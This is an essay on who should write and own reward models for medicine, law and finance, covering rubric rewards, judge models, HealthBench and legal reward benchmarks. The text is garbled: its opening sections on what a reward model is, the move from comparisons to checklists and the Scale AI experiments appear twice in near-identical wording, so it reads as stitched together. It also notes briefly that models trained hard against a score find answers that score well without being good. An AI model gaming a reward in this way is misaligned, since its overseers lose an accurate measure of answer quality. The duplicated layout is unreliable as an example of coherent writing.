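# Who should build and own reward models for medicine, law and finance

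## What a reward model is and which parts of it can be owned

A reward model scores an AI model's answers during training, so that the AI model learns to produce answers that score higher. Companies that build language models use one late in the process. By then the language model has read a very large amount of text and can continue almost any prompt fluently, but fluency does not make a careful answer more likely than a careless one. The developers have the language model answer the same question several times, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model's internal settings to make the high-scoring answers more likely. They repeat this many thousands of times, in a form of reinforcement learning, and the language model gradually comes to produce whatever kind of answer scores well. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes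 the reward model as a proxy for human preferences.

In medicine, law and finance, it matters a lot whose preferences those are. Someone has to decide whether an answer that sends a patient to hospital scores higher than one that reassures them, or whether a warning about risk scores higher than a clear recommendation. The decision could fall to the company that trains and sells the model (the vendor), a professional body, a regulator, or a consortium of all three. Who should do this work depends on what it involves, which has changed since 2022.

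### From comparisons to checklists

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the recipe behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking breaks up into pairs (four answers make six pairs, nine make thirty-six), and the researchers trained a second network to give every answer a single number, so that the preferred answer in each pair got the higher one. For each pair they minimised

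loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the network's number for an answer and σ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin and large when the order is wrong. The researchers then trained the language model against this network, with a penalty for straying from its starting point, because a model that chases the score too hard finds answers that score well without being good.

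Reward models are trained on comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people's marks are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Asking which of two answers is better avoids much of that inconsistency. Once the network has learned the pattern in people's choices, it replaces most of the human labour.

When a reward model is trained on labellers' choices, its standard is contained in thousands of those choices and in the parameters of a network, where nobody can read it. An outside group that wants a say, such as a cardiology society, therefore has no text to amend. These models also pick up on surface features such as length and formatting, and on the labellers' own biases. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to look for an alternative.

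In mathematics and programming, a machine can check whether a number matches the correct answer or a program passes its tests. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that many language tasks have no single answer a machine can check. Such tasks are common in professional work. A program can verify a currency conversion or a filing deadline, but not whether a client should settle or whether a retired couple hold too much of their savings in shares.

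Even a correct calculation can give the wrong answer to a medical question. One question in the dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours after his blood is found to be dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer (the one the dataset counts as correct) is about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is also risky. An automatic check for 780 would have rewarded the wrong treatment.

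Their alternative was the rubric, a written list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge model, which is simply another AI model given the task of grading, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, c is the judge model's verdict on it, and k is the number of criteria. The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the doctor corrects only part of the deficit at first, and fewer for showing the steps and using the patient's data. Gunjal and colleagues use the term "explicit aggregation" for combining the separate verdicts into one score with this weighted sum. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge model reads the whole rubric and returns a single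 score from 1 to 10.

In a modest experiment, the team, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each, labelling every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The weighted sum gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question sixteen times, and a cheaper OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the answers. The team tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The implicit version did best, scoring up to 31 percent higher in relative terms than a model trained on 1-to-10 marks that the judge gave without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

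A smaller follow-up bears more directly on who should write these things. The team trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, changing only the source of the reward, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Judge model's bare mark | 23.9% |
| Judge model's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by an AI model without reference answers | 32.0% |
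| Rubric by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric by an AI model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The bottom two rows give a professional body little reason to expect that its members' handwritten criteria will train a visibly better model, but they are encouraging for one that has a stock of good reference answers. I would not rely heavily on a one-point gap, though. All these figures also need care because gpt-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test in the main experiment, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases.

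## What a reward model is and which parts of it can be owned

A reward model is a system that scores an AI model's answers during training, so that the model learns to produce answers that score higher. Companies that build language models use one late in the process, when the model has already been trained on a very large amount of text. The model can then continue almost any prompt fluently, but fluency does not make a careful answer more likely than a careless one. The developers therefore have the model answer the same question several times, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. They repeat this many thousands of times, in a form of reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences.

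In medicine, law and finance, it matters a good deal whose preferences a reward model learns. Someone has to decide whether an answer that sends a patient to hospital scores higher than one that reassures, or whether a warning about risk scores higher than a clear recommendation. This could be the company that trains and sells the model (the vendor), a professional body, a regulator, or a consortium of these. Which of them should do the work depends on what it involves, and that has changed since 2022.

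### From comparisons to checklists

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the recipe behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking breaks up into pairs (four answers make six pairs, nine make thirty-six), and the researchers trained a second network to give every answer a single number, so that the preferred answer in each pair got the higher one. For each pair they minimised

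loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the network's number for an answer and σ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin and large when the order is wrong. The researchers then trained the language model against this network, with a penalty for straying from its starting point, because a model that chases the score too hard finds answers that score well without being good.

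People mark answers inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so reward models learn from comparisons instead of marks out of ten. Asking people which of two answers is better avoids much of this inconsistency. Once the network has learned the pattern in their choices, it replaces most of the human labour.

People outside the vendor would struggle to influence the standard this kind of reward model applies, because it is contained in thousands of labellers' choices and the parameters of a network, where nobody can read it. A cardiology society that disliked the result would have no written text to amend. These reward models also pick up on surface features such as length and formatting, and on the labellers' own biases. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to look for an alternative.

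In mathematics and programming, a machine can check an answer by comparing it with the correct number or running the program's tests. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many language tasks have no single answer that a machine can check. Such tasks are common in professional work. A program can verify a currency conversion or a filing deadline, but it cannot verify that a client should settle or that a retired couple hold too much of their savings in shares.

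Even a correct calculation can give the wrong answer. One question in the dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer (the one counted as correct) is about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is itself risky. An automatic check for 780 would have rewarded the wrong dose.

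Their alternative was the rubric, a written list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge model, which is simply another AI model given the task of grading, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, c is the judge model's verdict on it, and k is the number of criteria. The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the doctor corrects only part of the deficit at first, and fewer points for showing the steps and using the patient's data. Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation, where aggregation is the rule for combining separate verdicts into one score. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge model reads the whole rubric and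 returns a single score from 1 to 10.

The team at Scale AI, a data company, collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each, labelling every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For the weighted sum, they gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question sixteen times, and a cheaper OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the answers. The team then tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The implicit version did best, scoring up to 31 percent higher in relative terms than a model trained on 1-to-10 marks that the judge gave without a rubric. A single list of generic criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

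A smaller follow-up bears more directly on who should write these things. The team trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, varied the source of the reward, and tested on 1,000 other prompts:

| Source of the reward | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Judge model's bare mark | 23.9% |
| Judge model's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by an AI model without reference answers | 32.0% |
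| Rubric by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric by an AI model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The bottom two rows give a professional body little reason to expect that its members' handwritten criteria will train a visibly better model, but they are encouraging for a body that holds a stock of good reference answers. However, a one-point gap on one small model is weak evidence. In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases.

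The idea of writing the standard down predates this experiment. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces it to Constitutional AI in 2022, which steered a model with a short list of general principles, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which used combinations of plain-language rules as rewards for safety. The survey also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the vendors only partly document the practice.

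Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, are more favorable to rubrics in general but report some results that complicate the case for them. On one set of hard comparisons, replacing AI-written criteria with human ones raised judge models' accuracy by about 27 percent. The table above shows a near-tie instead, most likely because its AI author had reference answers to work from. On expert legal tasks, rubric scores correlated with the true quality ranking at only 0.15, compared with 0.91 for simple pairwise comparison. Some legal quality may therefore be impossible to break into rubric items, and a bar association that set out to write rubrics would need to find out early which of its work this applies to.

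### One question, two answers

Suppose a parent writes that their young baby has a fever. In the first weeks of life, a fever can be the only early sign of a serious infection, so getting the baby seen by a doctor matters most. A rubric for this question might look like this, with point values invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby to urgent care | 10 | met | missed |
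| Asks for age and temperature | 5 | met | met |
| Advises on fluids | 4 | missed | met |
| Advises on comfort | 4 | missed | met |
| Advises on medicine dosing | 4 | missed | met |
| Score | 27 | 15/27 = 0.56 | 17/27 = 0.63 |

Answer B scores higher, though no sensible paediatrician would prefer it. Every criterion is reasonable, and urgent care has twice the weight of any other. Training on this reward would push a model toward B, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents real models drifting that way under weighted sums. The result came from separate decisions about the criteria, the weights, the aggregation, the reference answers, the judge model, the training run and the held-out test, and a different party could have made each one.

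Professions seem well suited to writing the criteria. Clinicians already debate what age counts as "young", what temperature counts as a fever, and whether urgent care means tonight or tomorrow morning, and they publish the outcome. But the medical dataset from Gunjal and colleagues contains roughly 155,000 criteria, and no guideline committee will write that many by hand. Shan and Shao therefore treat the general principles as separate from the rubric generator, the AI model that turns those principles into criteria for a particular question. A paediatric society could write the rule about feverish infants and a vendor's generator could apply it to each prompt, though the society would also want to inspect what the generator produced.

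Changing the weights can reverse a verdict even when the criteria stay the same. If urgent care is worth 13 points instead of 10, Answer A scores 18/30 and Answer B 17/30. At 12 points the two answers tie, which illustrates Yazdani and colleagues' point that summed rewards can give the same score to quite different patterns of met criteria. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), developers may assign the weights themselves, learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or let them shift during training. How much the weights matter in practice is less clear. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's score rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

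Aggregation is a separate choice. Suppose the original points stay the same, but urgent care is grouped with the question about age and temperature, and an answer earns points for a group only if it meets everything in it. Answer A still scores 15/27. Answer B loses its 5 points for asking about age and temperature because it missed the urgent care criterion, and it falls to 12/27, or 0.44, below Answer A. A specialty society could write every criterion and every weight, and an engineer's choice of formula could still invert its priorities, probably without the society ever hearing about it.

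Reference answers are easy to overlook because they come before everything else. In the bicarbonate case, the criterion requiring "about 150" came directly from the reference answer, so whoever supplied that answer in effect wrote the most important line of the rubric. Hospitals, law firms and publishers hold a lot of such material.

The judge model decides whether "take her in if you're worried" counts as sending the baby to urgent care, and a lenient one would pass an answer that a strict one would fail. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by training one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same medical rubrics under five different judge models. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench and the trained versions scored from 0.296 to 0.339, so switching from the worst judge model to the best added about as much as training with the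 worst one did. The choice of judge model also changed the style of the answers. On a 1,000-prompt subset, 97 percent of answers trained under one judge model were at least 4,000 characters long, compared with 16 percent under another. The judge models in that study came from vendors, so the effect of an outside body's rubric would normally depend on how a vendor's model interprets it.

The training run covers everything else between the rubric and the finished model, including which questions developers use, how long they train, and how strongly they penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong enough penalty kept the trained model close to the untrained one under both reward designs tested. A vendor could therefore publicly adopt an outside rubric and barely change its product. Only a party with access to the model's parameters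 can carry out the run, which for the leading closed models means the vendor or someone to whom it gives access.

The last part is the held-out test, the questions and criteria that developers use only to check the result. For the feverish baby, a tester might ask whether the advice to seek care comes first or after a page of tips on hydration. Testing takes much the same skills as writing rewards. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring answers. They differ in how they are used, and a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Whoever holds the test therefore has to keep it out of the training data, and ideally also uses a different judge model from the one used in training. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) reports using Qwen3-8B to score answers during training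 and Qwen3-32B to grade the final results, although two models from one family may share blind spots.

### Authors, owners and professions

One party can write a part of a reward model and another can own it. The author decides what the model rewards, while the owner holds the legal right to use, license, change or withdraw that part. If a paediatric society writes fever criteria under a contract that assigns them to a vendor, the vendor owns them, and the society cannot make the vendor change them when medical advice changes. A part can also have several contributors. GPT-4o drafted the medical dataset's rubrics, guided by reference answers from existing collections, and Scale AI's researchers released the dataset for public use, so Liu and colleagues at Berkeley could run it with judge models they chose.

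Some parts of a reward model are easier to share between organisations than others. Any vendor could use a criterion about infant fever. But a general-purpose reward model also scores tone and when to refuse a request, and Gehrmann argues that such rewards are tied to the policies of the organisation that builds them. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single owner for the whole reward model.

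Medicine and law are regulated professions, and so are parts of finance. The state reserves certain work for licence holders, who must have trained and passed examinations. They owe the person they serve competence and confidentiality, and a lawyer also owes a loyalty that rules out acting for the other side. When they fail in those duties, a board or court can investigate, suspend them or end their career. In finance, an investment adviser in the United States must generally register and put the client's interest first, while an analyst who prepares a company's internal forecasts needs no licence. A language model cannot hold a licence, so professional standards apply to it only through the people who train it, the hospitals, firms and banks that deploy it, and the practitioners who sign its output.

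Four kinds of organization could plausibly write the reward for work in medicine, law and finance. Vendors run the training and can immediately see how changing the rubric affects the model. Professional bodies, such as medical specialty societies and bar associations, already write the guidelines and codes of conduct that practitioners work under. Regulators can make a standard binding on every vendor and punish those who ignore it. Consortia and standards bodies bring together companies, professionals, users and sometimes regulators to write shared rules.

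## The case for the companies that make the models

Vendors write most of these rewards today, and the first argument for leaving the job with them is that they also run the training. They can change a criterion, retrain, and see within the same training cycle whether the model's answers got better or merely longer. An outside author would have to ask the vendor to run that experiment and wait for the result. Vendors also see how people use their products, including when they describe only some of their symptoms or paste in a contract without asking a question. A committee drafting criteria from its members' experience would miss much of this.

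Vendors also have the strongest judge models. The choice of judge mattered a lot in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so a rubric author with a weak judge is at a large disadvantage. The product also carries the vendor's name. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a feverish baby, the parents will blame the company that made it, whoever wrote the rubric. A company can reasonably object to being held responsible for a standard it did not set, although the extent of its legal liability is unsettled.

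Vendors lack professional knowledge, so they hire individual doctors, lawyers and bankers, often through contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, to write questions, reference answers and rubrics. The vendor decides which criteria to keep and how to use them. Little of this work is public. The best-known exception is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025.

### HealthBench and its successor

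OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. AI models generated some of the 5,000 conversations, and people trying to make models fail produced others. The conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, and fall into seven themes, such as emergencies and handling uncertainty. The physicians wrote the 48,562 different criteria used for grading.

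Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the share of available points the answer earns, much as with Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, except that here a dangerous sentence cancels points earned elsewhere in the answer.

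OpenAI uses GPT-4.1, one of its own models, to judge which criteria an answer meets. It defended this choice by comparing the model's verdicts with those of physicians, and outsiders have since repeated the check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, using a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at 0.707, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. By this measure, GPT-4.1 is about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors' agreement with one another was well short of perfect.

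Specialists outside OpenAI mostly welcomed the benchmark. Earlier medical tests used multiple-choice exam questions, and models were already scoring close to 100 percent on them. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each response against physician-written criteria was a very good way to evaluate models.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without any help. OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers. A vendor might conclude that it needs doctors more to judge answers than to write them, although the gain from reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite.

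HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, and it depends much more on knowing how customers behave. It has 525 cases modelled on what clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases, according to the paper's abstract. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

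The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff, and 48.1 outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI picked cases that its own models found hard, which if anything should have lowered its scores relative to its rivals'. But physicians wrote the test conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, the top scorer, so it is unclear how much of its 11-point lead over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup and how much from the test's design.

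The same launch shows how much expert review a vendor can arrange. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 of its models' responses. Before the release, doctors tried the product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6 percent of the responses safe and accurate. A medical society might be able to recruit better reviewers, but it would depend on the vendor for the responses to review.

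### A company's rubric as everyone's yardstick

Agnoli and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews, which appear above search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions and graded the overviews against criteria written by OpenAI's physicians, with OpenAI's model as the judge. They graded this way because there were 41,180 criteria, far too many to grade by hand, and their own coders had no clinical training.

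The overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points, scoring 54.2 percent on accuracy and 21.6 percent on completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 percent of the overviews contained it. These figures are worrying, though the completeness score is probably low partly because of the format. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians wrote their criteria for a chatbot that can ask questions and continue the conversation.

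*InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark for inclusive healthcare, also incorporates HealthBench Professional and follows OpenAI's scoring procedure, including its adjustment for length. Researchers needed a large set of physician-written criteria and OpenAI had published one, though no medical authority had appointed it to set the standard.

Gunjal and colleagues' follow-up experiment showed that turning HealthBench, a test, into a reward takes little work. A company that writes the most popular test therefore has a good chance of also writing part of other developers' rewards.

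### General models as judges of legal work

The most direct test of the vendors' claim to have the best AI judges comes from law. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to mainly Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote rubrics based on reference answers. About 30 AI models then answered the questions, and either fixed rules or a proprietary model scored the answers. Human annotators checked every pair and kept only those where they agreed with the automatic scoring about which answer was better.

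A judge scores a point when it picks the better of two answers, so guessing gives 50 percent. Some judges were also tested with access to the reference answer.

| Judge | Alone | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (general) | 86.85% | 91.81% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 80.54% | 88.73% |
| Qwen3-14B (general, open) | 77.84% | 86.14% |
| Qwen3-8B (general, open) | 75.69% | 82.26% |
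| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM (best fine-tuned reward model) | 78.25% | not reported |
| LegalOne-8B (legal specialist) | 74.68% | not reported |

Vendors can fairly cite this table, in which the best general model beat the best purpose-built reward model by more than eight points, and a model specialised in law did slightly worse than a general one of similar size. Huang and colleagues also had ten of the judges pick the best of four answers from a small model. The judges' ranking on the benchmark almost perfectly predicted how much their picks improved the results, although this check used only 50 questions from each of two outside tests.

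Much of the gap probably comes from size. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a fine-tuned reward model, scored 78.14 percent, about two and a half points higher than plain Qwen3-8B. Training a model to judge seems to help a little, but not enough to match a far larger general model. The way the researchers chose the pairs may also inflate the scores of large general models. For open-ended tasks, a proprietary model made the first selection, and the annotators dropped the pairs where they thought it was wrong. Those are the pairs that similar models are most likely to get wrong.

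The results in the right-hand column weaken the vendors' case. With the reference answers, Qwen3-14B, which anyone can download and run, scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 without them. An outside body with good reference answers could therefore make up for most of the disadvantage of not having the best judge.

None of this means vendors should write the criteria. Legal annotators wrote the rubrics behind the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues had five judge models write their own rubrics before comparing two answers, four models' scores changed by little more than a point at most, while Kimi-K2.5's fell from 80.65 to 71.83 percent. The researchers suspect that model-written rubrics rely on generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and miss the legal issue that decides the case. Their results support using a vendor's model to apply a rubric written by a lawyer.

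Outsiders have also had some success in training legal reward models. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to define good legal answers by their style, their legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and their chain of reasoning. Their small reward model for style chose correctly 81.75 percent of the time, against 78.50 percent for a general Skywork reward model. On legal elements, the Skywork model scored higher, with 68.04 percent against 66.32 percent.

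Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, got a much larger improvement on a narrower skill. Their benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, is a separate one. They started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and trained models to prefer answers that stick to the supplied documents, and to prefer a refusal when the documents do not contain the answer. The best training mix raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points. Huang and colleagues gained only about three points from training Qwen3-8B on 39,000 legal pairs, so the quality of the pairs may matter more than their number. However, an AI judge labelled the Victorian pairs, so even this project relied on a vendor's model.

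### General models against specialised clinical tools

A related argument for the big vendors is that their general training already produces better medical answers than products designed for medicine. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with two assistants for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 exam-style questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored 97.0 percent, UpToDate 75.2 and OpenEvidence 74.3. The gap was smaller on the exam questions, where GPT-5 scored 96.2 percent and the clinical tools just under 90.

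The review file for the final version, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, shows that the peer reviewers were not satisfied. An OpenAI model had won on a test that OpenAI wrote and an OpenAI model graded. One reviewer called this an "unavoidable epistemic circularity" and argued that it favoured models trained toward a similar style, even if none had seen the questions. They might well have seen them, since both tests were public. The researchers had also used programming interfaces for the general models but typed the clinical tools' questions into a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits can change the answers. Another reviewer asked whether it was fair to mark tools meant for professionals on communication, if that included communication with patients.

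Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single OpenAI judge with a majority vote among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also added 100 real questions clinicians had asked a private GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models scored between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The physicians found no significant difference in harmful content or hallucinations.

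The questions had never been public, which answers the contamination objection well. The study's only response to the browser objection is that the clinical tools offered no public programming interface. The sample also has its own bias, because it consists of questions that clinicians had already chosen to ask a general chatbot.

The new results also hint that the reviewers were right about OpenAI's models having an advantage on OpenAI's own test, HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports published HealthBench scores of 88.0 percent for GPT and 79.3 percent for Gemini, but Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT on the hospital questions. All three general models still outscored the clinical tools on those questions.

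*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the public dispute that the study's publication started in June 2026. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, one of the authors, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as required. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who rated the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the original study, thought a holistic rating would favour the general models because they are more fluent.

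The comparison weakens the idea that medicine needs a specialist developer. It bears much less on who should write the reward, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate are also companies' products, and nobody outside those companies knows how they trained their systems. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models also failed to beat several general ones, but the models differed in age, scale and overall capability as well as in medical training, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

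### When the deployer writes the rubric

A bank or hospital that uses a model could write the rubric itself, instead of the company that makes the model, and so turn its own experts' judgement into a reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues did this at Vanguard, the investment company, to train a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026).

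The experts graded only about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping key names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). They checked the rubric scores against the experts' grades, then had a judge model apply the rubric throughout training. The full reward was

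R = a × (search score) + (1 − a) × (rubric score)

with the rubric's share, 1 − a, set at 15, 30 or 45 percent.

A graded score matters here because the training method compares eight attempts at the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt, all eight fail 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The researchers found that, before training, the pass-or-fail reward produced differing scores in only 6.5 percent of groups, compared with about 44 percent for the reward that included the rubric.

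With the original questions, the right document was among the top three results 71.9 percent of the time. Rewriting the questions after training with the pass-or-fail reward lowered that to 68.0 percent. Training with a graded search score but no rubric only matched the result for the original questions. Adding the rubric raised the figure to 74.0 percent, and the rubric's exact share of the reward made little difference.

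This result is attractive for an organisation with few experts to spare. A mid-sized law firm could produce a hundred graded examples, and the deployer trained a small open model without a large vendor's cooperation. But the test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial documents, and none of the four criteria concerned finance. It is much less clear whether a hundred examples could capture what makes investment advice suitable. The researchers also warn that a few experts' blind spots would spread through everything the trained system does.

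### Whom the hired experts speak for

The same worry applies to HealthBench on a larger scale. OpenAI chose the 262 physicians. They do not speak for their profession, and no medical society is responsible for what they wrote. A guideline committee can reopen a recommendation when its members object, but a physician whose contract has ended has no right to demand a change. One of the peer reviewers of the clinical tools study made the more basic complaint that each rubric relies on a small number of physicians, and that outsiders do not know how good those physicians were.

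Vendors can reasonably reply that physicians with experience in 60 countries are a broader group than any national society could assemble from its own members. For HealthBench Professional, at least three of them had to work through each rubric. OpenAI published the criteria, so anyone who thinks one is wrong can say so or leave it out. Vendors could add that they will train their models this year anyway, and that waiting for every relevant profession in every country to agree on a mandate would mean training on something worse.

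This is better evidence that the companies can build good reward models than that they should decide what those models reward. Agnoli and colleagues' check shows that GPT-4.1 applies the criteria much as physicians would, but it cannot show that the criteria are right or that the points assigned to them reflect what the profession thinks matters most. Publishing the criteria also opens only the test to scrutiny. Shan and Shao found that vendors only partly document the criteria they use in training, so a cardiologist who disagrees with a criterion in HealthBench can point to it but cannot find out whether it is also in the reward.

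## The case for professional bodies

Medicine and law had ways of deciding what counts as good work long before language models, and supporters of professional bodies see no reason for companies to build rival ones. Specialty societies and bar associations publish guidelines and codes of conduct under their own names, and a member who thinks a recommendation is wrong knows which committee to write to. Professional standards also carry more weight than a vendor's internal instructions, because a practitioner who falls far enough short of them can lose the right to practise.

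The bodies that write professional standards often cannot enforce them, which weakens the argument from discipline. In the United States, state medical boards discipline doctors and state supreme courts discipline lawyers, while a cardiology society can do little more than expel a member. The case for letting a society write rewards therefore rests mostly on how it reaches its recommendations, and medicine's methods for this are well ahead of those in law and finance.

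### How a clinical guideline is made

A guideline panel starts with a question narrow enough for research to answer, usually one that specifies a population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). For example, in adults with sciatica, does supervised exercise reduce pain more than advice to stay active? Reviewers then carry out a systematic review, in which they search for every relevant study, apply selection rules they fixed in advance, and combine the studies that qualify. This makes it hard for anyone to cite only the trials they like.

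Reviewers then grade the evidence, often using a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, they rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start with a higher rating than observational studies. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower a rating: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies covered somewhat different patients or treatments) and publication bias. Reviewers can raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining distortion would have made it look smaller.

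The panel then decides what to recommend, based on more than the grade. In *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, which covers food allergy in children, the panel also weighed harms, patients' preferences, cost, equity and feasibility. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, while a conditional one means it is less sure.

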